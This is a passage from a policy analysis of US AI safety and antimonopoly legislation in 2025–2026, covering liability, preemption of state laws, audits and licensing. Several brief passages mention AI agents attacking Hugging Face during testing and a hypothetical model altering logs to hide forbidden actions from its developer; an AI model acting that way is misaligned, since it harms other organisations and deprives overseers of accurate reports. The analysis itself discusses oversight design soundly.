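MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation also welcomed the bill. The group's president, Brad Carson, wanted federal oversight to protect national security, families and workers.

### How much of the bill is about monopoly

S. 2938 lists "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" as one kind of adverse AI incident. The Secretary's plan must also assess whether the systems tested could "threaten economic competition". These phrases are the bill's clearest link between the two agendas, because under them the government would look for harm to competition in the same programme as loss of control.

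The bill's tests have only a weak link to competition. Testers can find out whether a model deceives its operators by giving it a chance to do so, but they can't test a model to learn whether Google is using Chrome to disadvantage other AI companies, because that depends almost entirely on Google's contracts and products. The bill doesn't authorise the department to collect information about investments, cloud prices or exclusive deals. The Secretary could recommend new rules to protect competition, but would be relying on evidence mostly suited to other questions.

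The bill's supporters seem to have paid little attention to its reference to economic competition. In their statements to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, Hawley mentioned national security, civil liberties and labour protections, and Blumenthal mentioned infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Neither mentioned competition. MIRI's account of the risks that the programme would evaluate leaves out the whole clause containing the reference. These supporters would probably still back S. 2938 without the words "economic competition".

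Warren has approached the overlap from the antimonopoly side. In December 2024, she and the Republican Eric Schmitt proposed a bill to make the Pentagon hold real competitions for cloud and AI contracts, so that it wouldn't depend on one or two suppliers. The bill wouldn't make any model safer, but it would reduce the danger that *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes, of a government that can't function without a particular AI company.

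California's SB 1047 went further than any of these bills by combining safety duties for developers with rules on cloud prices. Senators may have practical reasons not to combine the two. A combined bill would attract the opponents of every part, and separate bills let Hawley find a different partner for each. He wrote S. 2938 with Blumenthal, the AI LEAD Act with the Democrat Dick Durbin, and a later bill on hacking with the Democrat Chris Murphy.

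### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on the same day as S. 2938. It would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over a harmful chatbot much as they can over a dangerous toy. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), an injured person could win against a developer by proving any of these:

- *Careless design.* The developer didn't take reasonable care, and this caused the harm. Usually the person must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
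- *Inadequate warnings.* The developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, and didn't give reasonable instructions or warnings.
- *A broken promise.* The developer made a specific claim about the product that turned out to be false.
- *A dangerous defect.* The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse. This is *strict liability*, so the developer must pay even if it took every possible care.

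Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue under the act. It would override only state laws that conflict with it and would let states keep stronger protections, so it is close to a federal minimum standard.

It would also protect some small businesses from their suppliers. Suppose a clinic rents a chatbot from a large AI company to answer patients' questions, and the chatbot tells a patient to stop taking an essential medicine. If the patient sues both, the clinic can ask the court to drop it from the case, provided that it hasn't altered or misused the chatbot. The developer must also be in court and able to pay; otherwise, the clinic may have to pay in its place. Any contract terms that made the clinic sign away its rights would be unenforceable. Antimonopoly advocates have good reason to like this provision, because a clinic with only a few possible suppliers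 could not negotiate better terms itself.

The act would be less useful after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Although the act mentions harm to businesses, its list of who can sue includes individuals but not companies. Several of its legal tests also concern a product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, and OpenAI hadn't yet sold the models it was testing.

Hawley's bill with Murphy deals with such attacks directly. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the bill would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley said the civil part would cover reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is usually harder to prove than carelessness. At a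 hearing Hawley chaired on 30 September, law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead and warned that laws written for human hackers may require proof of intent.

Reason objects that the AI LEAD Act and S. 2938 would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" and so weaken America's lead in AI. It also says Hawley exaggerates how soon AI will take people's jobs. The complaint about cost is strongest for small companies, because the AI LEAD Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a start-up's spam filter. Hawley would probably answer with the comparison he made when he introduced the act, that a parent can already sue the maker of a toy car that breaks and injures a child. Small toymakers operate under that rule, but they can predict how a toy will break much better than a developer can predict what a chatbot will say.

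The National Law Review also warns that people could sue over harm that happened before the act became law. This may be fair to the victims, but it does little for safety because companies can no longer prevent that harm.

The groups that praised the act in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center. Both work on behalf of people who sue companies, and neither is an AI safety or antimonopoly group.

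### Sanders and the data centres

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains with workers, and prevent it from raising electricity prices or damaging communities and the environment. It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections.

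The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) says the ban would cover any facility that develops or runs AI models "at scale", as well as other data centres with a peak load above 20 megawatts if they use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

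Another reason for antimonopoly advocates to worry is that the bill might strengthen the largest companies' position against everyone else, even though it would hurt their plans for growth. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could keep using the enormous data centres they already have, while a new competitor could not build any. A ban that lasted several years would also make computing scarcer and existing data centres more valuable.

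A week after the announcement, *AI populism's safety problem*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that alliances like this are a bad fit for safety advocates. It objected that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective" and doesn't explain how to reach an international treaty. But it mainly objected that safety advocates are "a very junior partner" in the movement against AI. Environmental groups and unions have more members and lobbyists, it argued, so they will usually prevail when the partners have to choose between their goals. Sanders talked at length about human extinction when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" to describe deepfakes, electricity bills and government surveillance.

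Later events partly support this prediction. In March, Sanders' office listed "the future of humanity" among the things that harmful AI products threatened. In June, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) repeated most of that sentence but replaced those words with "long-term economic and social stability". In the same release, her office also asked for new reports on data centres' finances, water use and wages.

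Sanders moved the other way, and by September he was proposing a bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas to ban superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as an attempt to slow AI development dramatically. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Sanders still spoke as a populist, saying that the future of humanity could not be left to "Big Tech oligarchs" (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). His example shows that a populist can take extinction seriously. But safety advocates who rely on him depend on one senator in his eighties, and Transformer doubts that the concern about extinction will survive when Ocasio-Cortez succeeds him as leader of the populist left.

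Transformer concedes that the alliance may be the only way to get politicians to consider existential risk at all, because the prospects for strong, expert-designed rules are also poor. It doesn't tell safety advocates to leave the alliance.

### Progress and the 2026 elections

None of the bills on catastrophic risk or liability has reached a vote on the Senate floor.

| Bill | Senators backing it | Progress |
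|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley, Blumenthal, Blackburn | Referred to the Commerce Committee |
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin, Hawley, Peter Welch, Angus King, Blackburn | Referred to the Judiciary Committee |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders | Referred to the Commerce Committee |
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal and others | Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously |

PRIA lists the sponsors of S. 2938 and the AI LEAD Act. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) lists Sanders as the only sponsor of the Senate's data centre bill. The House version had nine co-sponsors besides Ocasio-Cortez.

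The GUARD Act, the only one of these bills to make progress, would ban AI companions for minors and punish companies whose chatbots encourage minors to harm themselves. Parents of children who had died or hurt themselves watched the committee approve it, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal can evidently win over their colleagues when affected families are present, but there are no such families for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

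When Blackburn cosponsored S. 2938, her seat on the Commerce Committee looked like it might get the bill a hearing there, though industry opposition could still stop it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). After the summer's attacks by AI agents, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Republican senator John Kennedy said that passing an AI bill before the elections "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). At Hawley's hearing, fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China.

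In November 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Democrats will decide which bills get a hearing, and most of them have been more willing than Republicans to support mandatory safety rules. Solender reported that Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, had suggested a bipartisan committee on AI if his party won the House.

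The change has some drawbacks for these bills. Any that Congress doesn't pass by early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act needs a new lead sponsor. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship, though Democrats will need votes from Republicans like him to reach 60. President Trump, who in September called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", can still veto any bill Congress passes.

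Cantwell, the most senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it and would then decide whether it takes up bills like S. 2938. Transformer reported in the spring that she was open to negotiating over the White House's AI framework, even though the White House wanted to override state laws.

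## Whether to trade state laws for federal safety rules

The 2025 moratorium was easy for both camps to reject because it offered nothing in return for the state laws it blocked. A bill that replaced state laws with serious federal safety rules would be harder to reject. People who mainly fear catastrophe might accept that trade, because one strong national rule could do more good than many weak state ones. Those who worry mainly about corporate power might refuse it, because state laws can still constrain a company that has captured a federal agency.

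The Great American AI Act forced advocates to choose whether to give up state laws in exchange for federal safety rules. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had championed the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026, with the support of two more House members from each party.

### What the draft offered

Many of the safety rules come from SB 53. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists these main duties:

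- *Safety frameworks.* Large developers must publish one and follow it.
- *Incident reports.* Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, with the same deadlines as in California.
- *Independent audits.* Each large developer must hire an auditor that holds a licence from CAISI. The auditor checks whether the company follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough.
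- *Whistleblowers.* Companies may not punish employees or contractors for reporting violations of federal AI law.

Breaking the disclosure rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which currently gets $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

The audits are the biggest improvement over state law. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits, but Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that the companies pay the auditors and the state has no explicit power to write rules for auditors. He expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. CAISI could set minimum standards for auditors and revoke the licences of bad ones.

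Bullock also found two serious weaknesses. It isn't clear what happens when an auditor decides that a company's precautions are inadequate, and the whistleblower section doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix both. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an aide said the version introduced in Congress would require companies to do whatever the auditor considered necessary.

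### What the states would give up

For three years, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. General laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer privacy, would still apply, and people could still sue over defective products.

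Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, replacing them with similar federal duties. It would also override AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content, with no binding replacement for either.

This makes the trade worse for antimonopoly advocates than for safety advocates. Safety advocates would lose three state laws but get a federal version with audits, while antimonopoly advocates, who have more reason to value AB 2013, would get nothing to replace it. Trahan's office objects that AB 2013 burdens start-ups and open-source developers as well as the leading companies. That is a reasonable antimonopoly complaint, but Congress could exempt small developers without exempting OpenAI and Google.

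Lawyers disagree about how many other laws the clause would block. Suppose a state bans chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that a company can obey such a law only by training its model differently, so the law regulates development. Bullock thinks courts might agree. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pork. California could not regulate slaughterhouses directly, and the Court held that the ban in effect told them how to operate.

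*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, from the newsletter Out of Control, replies that Bullock keeps leaving out the word "model". The draft defines a model as a set of trained parameters, so the chatbot a company builds around it is a separate product that states could still regulate. The chatbot's operator could comply with state laws by adding filters, age checks or human review, without retraining the model.

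*Out of Control* is probably right about most current chatbot laws. Idaho's, for example, exempts a model's developer from liability for violations by another company that runs a chatbot. The line is less clear for harms that a filter can't catch, such as a hiring model that favours men. LawAI has compared deciding which government should regulate a new technology, before knowing what the rules will be, to furnishing an office building before drawing the blueprints.

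### How the camps responded

Transformer called the draft the "best, most serious AI safety bill yet" but reported that the safety community was divided over whether it was good enough. Most of the organisations that took a public position opposed it, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. MacKenzie reports in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* that Encode joined Public Citizen and Demand Progress in a petition against the preemption clause, and that the petition gathered thousands of signatures in Trahan's home state. The petition is the clearest case of the two camps working together against the draft.

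The best-known defence of the trade came from the policy writer Anton Leicht, who argued that the government urgently needs to start building the expertise to regulate AI. Transformer named no safety organisation that endorsed the draft or declared itself neutral. But Bullock, who judged the draft "net-negative" as written, thought an overwhelming majority of the safety community would support it or stay neutral if it clearly overrode only the three frontier safety laws. Many safety advocates, then, objected to the range of state laws the draft would override rather than to the idea of a trade.

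Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would never oppose a thoughtful federal framework just for being too modest. It objected that this one contained "no substantive requirements for model safety" and turned the states' minimum into a federal maximum. That gives too little credit to the audits, which would examine whether a company's precautions are adequate. But unless the company has to act on the auditor's findings, the criticism is close to the truth.

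Demand Progress then organized a letter from more than 130 groups asking Congress to reject the bill. *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* names Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America and the service workers' union SEIU among the signatories, but no AI safety group. The letter called states "the only enforcers in the country" protecting people from AI. Republican representative Erin Houchin supported the draft by claiming that companies face a patchwork of fifty different laws. The letter disputed this, saying that the few laws states had passed were deliberately similar. This is a good answer for frontier models, since California, New York and Illinois copied much of the same text, but it is less convincing for AI laws in general.

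On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states sent their own letter, warning that technology companies would "weaponize" the clause in court against laws that Congress never meant to override. The Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. The signatories had an interest in keeping their powers, made up fewer than 3% of the country's state legislators, and had help writing the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation. But the nearly even split between the parties shows that opposition to preemption was not confined to Democrats.

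None of these groups was likely to decide the draft's fate. On the day of the draft's release, a commission of House Democrats said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026)). In Transformer's view, Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections. It reported that Republican leaders were sceptical of the draft too.

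### New York's law under a floor and under full preemption

If Congress had passed the draft's safety rules, it could have made them a federal floor and left the RAISE Act in force, or overridden the RAISE Act completely, as Trahan's office intended. This table uses the comparison of the federal and state rules in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | RAISE Act alone | Federal floor | Full preemption |
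|---|---|---|---|
| A model hides forbidden actions from its developer | Report to New York within 72 hours | Report to New York within 72 hours | Perhaps no report |
| AI agents attack another company, but nobody is hurt | Probably no report | Probably a federal report within 15 days | Probably a federal report within 15 days |
| Independent audits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Both state and federal penalties | $1 million a day |
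| Filings about who owns the developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can write stricter rules | New York | New York and the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department |

Suppose again that a developer finds its model altering logs to hide forbidden actions. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out this kind of deception, so under full preemption the company might not have to tell anyone. An auditor might discover the deception at the next review, up to six months later.

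The federal rules are stronger in the second row. The draft doesn't require actual harm for an incident to be reportable, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Full preemption would therefore close this gap in the state laws but open another, while a federal floor would close it without creating a new one.

The ownership filings matter most to antimonopoly advocates because they could help show which investors influence a developer. Like AB 2013, the filings would disappear without a federal replacement.

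For both camps, a floor is at least as good as full preemption in every row of the table. Developers would have to do some duplicate paperwork, which a company with $500 million in revenue can easily handle. The case for full preemption is political. Obernolte accepted safety rules he might otherwise have opposed because Trahan accepted limits on the states. If Congress won't pass a floor, advocates have to choose between the first and last columns, which is a much closer choice.

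The preemption clause would expire after three years, but Trahan's office gives no expiry date for the safety duties. Unless Congress renewed the clause, the act would therefore become a federal floor, which makes the trade considerably better than permanent preemption. Even so, Bullock worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when more capable models might make stricter rules politically possible.

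### Whether states are harder to capture

Part of the antimonopoly case for state laws is that a company has to win in every state that tries to regulate it, rather than just once in Congress. If a company had an 80% chance of weakening each state's bill, and the outcomes were independent, it would still lose in at least one of five states about two-thirds of the time. Even one loss can matter, because a strict law in a large state can change what the company does everywhere.

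The fights affect each other, though, because states copy each other's compromises as well as their good ideas. New York's governor, for example, used California's weakened SB 53 as a model for weakening the RAISE Act.

Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* gives a different reason to keep the states involved, which is that independent legislatures notice different problems. He wants Congress to set minimum rules for the risks it is best placed to handle, such as threats to national security, and let states go further. Weinberg founded DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google, so at least one founder of a smaller technology company doesn't think he needs protection from state laws.

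In response to the fear of capture, Trahan's office said the federal government would not be "a single point of failure", because state attorneys general could ask to receive the companies' confidential reports and could sue to enforce the federal rules. This would help if the Commerce Department refused to enforce the law, which is a real possibility because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has been sceptical of AI safety concerns. But if the department wrote weak rules, the states could only enforce those.

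On the other hand, a state may be independent and still achieve little. Bullock notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a very thin safety framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these frameworks. Bullock also argues that without a federal law, the government will improvise. State laws did not prevent it from using export controls in June to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone.

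### Anthropic's bill

Six days after the draft came out, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). On 16 October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been privately circulating in Congress. The bill's federal rules were much weaker than Anthropic's statement had suggested.

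In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan developed from their draft. Both bills would override state frontier safety laws and preserve child-safety laws. But under Anthropic's bill, auditors would need no licence and could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer.

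The preemption clause went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. State courts could still make a developer compensate victims afterwards, but compensation is little use if the damage is irreversible. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, said that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create federal rules that "can evolve in time".

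Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied within days in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said preemption in AI safety should be "scalpel-like" and promised to make clearer that states could set standards for auditors and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any safety law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. Mowshowitz considered the promised changes an improvement but still thought the bill fell far short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic says states should require in exchange for preemption.

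Hashim says the bill is better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. Its preemption clause is still good evidence for the antimonopoly camp's suspicion of such trades, because it came from the company that had most often asked for regulation. But many of the angriest critics were safety advocates, so fear of catastrophe evidently doesn't make people accept just any federal law.

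### Evidence that would change the answer

How much states would give up in this trade depends on how they enforce their AI laws. The most important case so far, California's November lawsuit against OpenAI, relies on older laws that apply to every industry, and the Great American AI Act would probably have left those laws in place. If attorneys general keep winning with general laws, states would lose little by giving up their frontier safety laws. They would lose much more if California starts collecting penalties under SB 53, or if New York's new office writes demanding rules once the RAISE Act takes effect.

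Advocates can judge part of a federal replacement's strength from its text, by checking whether companies must act on an auditor's findings and whether an agency can update the rules. They can judge the rest only after the law passes, because Congress can authorise $100 million for CAISI without providing the money, and licensing auditors does little if bad ones keep their licences.

Opponents of the draft were also betting that a later Congress would offer better terms. The Democrats' victory in November made that more likely, though a veto remains possible. How long an advocate can wait depends on when they expect AI to become dangerous. Someone who expects it by 2028 has a strong reason to accept an imperfect federal law now, but that law would also block stricter state laws in the years when they might matter most.

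## Binding standards, licences and approval before release

By September 2026, AI safety groups and several antimonopoly groups agreed that the federal government should decide how safe an advanced AI model has to be, but not on whether a company should need permission to release one. An official who can refuse permission can stop a dangerous model, but can also keep a new competitor out of the market.

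### What the September letter asked for

Senate negotiators were already working on a bill. On 14 September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that their draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Two days later, 20 organisations sent the Senate's leaders the letter that ARI published. It made three demands:

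- *Standards.* The government should set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards", instead of leaving companies to write their own.
- *Audits.* Independent auditors should examine advanced models and the way companies develop them, whether or not the companies agree.
- *A federal floor.* States should keep the right to go further than Congress.

The signatories called these demands a minimum and said that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Public Citizen, Demand Progress Action, the Tech Oversight Project and Economic Security Project Action all signed the letter, less than three years after von Thun had dismissed planetary extinction as a far-off distraction. These groups evidently no longer saw extinction risk as a trick by the AI companies, though their signatures don't prove that they worry about it much.

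The letter asks for more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally or to the public. It doesn't mention licences or say what should happen to a model that does badly, so groups that disagree about licences could both sign it.

### Four powers and three bills

The government could have any of these powers over a frontier model, from the mildest to the most intrusive:

1. *Setting standards.* An agency might require developers to test hacking agents only on computers with no route to the internet. A company that ignored the rule would pay a fine.
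2. *Requiring audits.* An outsider checks whether the company follows the standards. If there are no standards, the auditor can only check the company's own promises.
3. *Blocking a dangerous model.* The company can release its model unless officials find a serious danger and order it to stop.
4. *Requiring permission.* The company can't release its model until officials approve it. This is licensing.

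Blocking and licensing differ most when officials do nothing. Suppose a start-up finishes a model in March, but the agency's testers are busy until June. If the agency only has the power to block, the start-up can start selling the model in March, even if it is dangerous. Under a licensing rule, the start-up has to wait until June, even if the model is harmless. An understaffed agency therefore puts the public at risk if it relies on blocking, and small companies at risk if it relies on licensing.

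By early December 2026, three serious proposals for frontier AI were before Congress. Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only bipartisan proposal of the three because Maloy is a Republican. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

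| Power | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | No binding federal safety standards | Whatever a model must satisfy to win approval | Yes |
| Requiring audits or tests | Yes, by independent organisations | Yes, by independent organisations | Yes, by government evaluators inside the companies |
| Blocking a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
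| Requiring permission | No | Yes | No, but evaluators test models before deployment |

The older S. 2938 would require developers to take part in federal testing before release. It would also have officials draft a plan for permanent oversight, which MIRI notes could include licensing.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so all meet the letter's third demand. The FRONTIER Act does not meet the first, which the signatories described as the minimum. The MONITOR Act goes beyond the letter by requiring approval. The SAFE AI Act matches the letter most closely. Rep. Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

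The SAFE draft might work much like a licence in practice. If government evaluators must test a model before anyone uses it, a shortage of evaluators would delay its release just as a shortage of licensing officials would. The draft also has the most ambitious rules on the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues point out that it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

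Companies wouldn't have to meet most of the bill's requirements until 18 months after Congress passed it, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost at once.

### The safety case for asking first

Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, so they work badly if the harm is irreversible or costs more than the company owns. For this reason, Askell and colleagues doubted that the threat of damages would make AI developers careful enough. A licence also makes the company, which knows far more about its model than anyone else, prove that the model is safe. If officials only have the power to block a release, they have to find the danger themselves.

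Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of its safety was poor and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies around the world but only 17 in the United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug.

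Kelsey managed with only a power to object, but she had to be unusually stubborn to keep using it against a company that wanted an answer, which is a good reason to prefer a licence. However, requiring approval before sale doesn't protect people from what a company does before the sale. Some of the 17 American babies were harmed because the company had given doctors samples before the FDA had decided anything.

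AI has the same gap, as shown when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. More mandatory testing might cause more accidents like this, because testers have to let a model try dangerous things to learn whether it can do them. A binding standard for isolating the test would have been more useful than a licence. The SAFE draft requires tests before companies use a model internally, but those tests also need to be safe.

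Licensing also requires someone who can judge the applications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement for testing before release would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. It adds that with about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch.

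*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, favours government-licensed private verifiers because good tests don't exist yet and somebody has to invent them quickly. It says experts can learn a lot by attacking a model but can't tell when they have done enough to call it safe. If that is right, a strict licensing agency would have to refuse every very capable model, and a lenient one would be guessing. Many safety advocates would accept the refusals, but someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is tiny would see them as an expensive ban based on ignorance.

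### How a licence could protect large companies

In May 2023, Sam Altman told the Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. CSIS later described OpenAI as openly advocating licences at the time. Altman also said the rules shouldn't slow down small start-ups, but OpenAI was then the market leader, and many people thought it was asking Congress to keep competitors from catching up.

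The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied the next month in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They expected the cost of building a given model to keep falling until too many people could afford to build it for licensing to stop them. They also thought licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and make everyone rely on the same few models, so a flaw in one would have widespread effects. If they are right, licensing would harm competition and make AI less safe.

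The capture argument against licences has several premises:

1. Getting a licence costs every company about the same, so small companies find it harder to afford.
2. The agency has to learn about the technology from the largest companies, and comes to see things their way.
3. Officials can refuse or delay a new company's application.
4. Without the licence, new companies would have entered the market and competed.

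**Costs.** Suppose an approval costs $20 million. That is 20% of the budget of a start-up with $100 million, but only 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers:

- *Frontier developers* have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever their revenue.
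- *Large frontier developers* have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years.
- *Very large frontier developers* have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

Only the very large developers must hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessments. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that there are about five such developers. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, one co-sponsor said the spending thresholds let smaller companies build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a large company couldn't persuade officials to extend the duties to smaller rivals. This also weakens safety, because officials couldn't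 extend the duties if cheaper models became dangerous.

Other industries show that requiring approval can reduce entry, though it is hard to tell by how much. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 American drug law and about 16 a year afterwards. The law also began requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked, which takes longer and more expensive trials. Introductions fell in Britain too, where regulation was lighter, so the American law can't explain the whole drop.

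When few new firms enter a licensed industry, the licence may not be the main cause. After the 2008 financial crisis, the number of new American banks fell from more than 100 a year to almost none. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2016) estimated that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without stricter regulation, because interest rates were low and demand was weak, although bankers often blamed the regulation.

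Small companies still invent many new drugs despite the FDA's approval requirements, but they often sell the drug, or the whole company, to a larger firm that can pay for the trials. This is only mildly reassuring to an antimonopoly advocate, because AI start-ups already depend on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for money and computing power. An expensive licence would give them another reason to sell.

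**Expertise.** In the best-known recent failure of this kind, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes later crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had full power to refuse approval, but it relied too much on Boeing to tell it when to do so.

The U.S. House of Representatives text is meant to prevent this by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. These are good rules, but a verifier with only about five possible customers can't easily risk offending one of them. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE draft, don't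 need customers, but they may hope for better-paid jobs at the companies they inspect.

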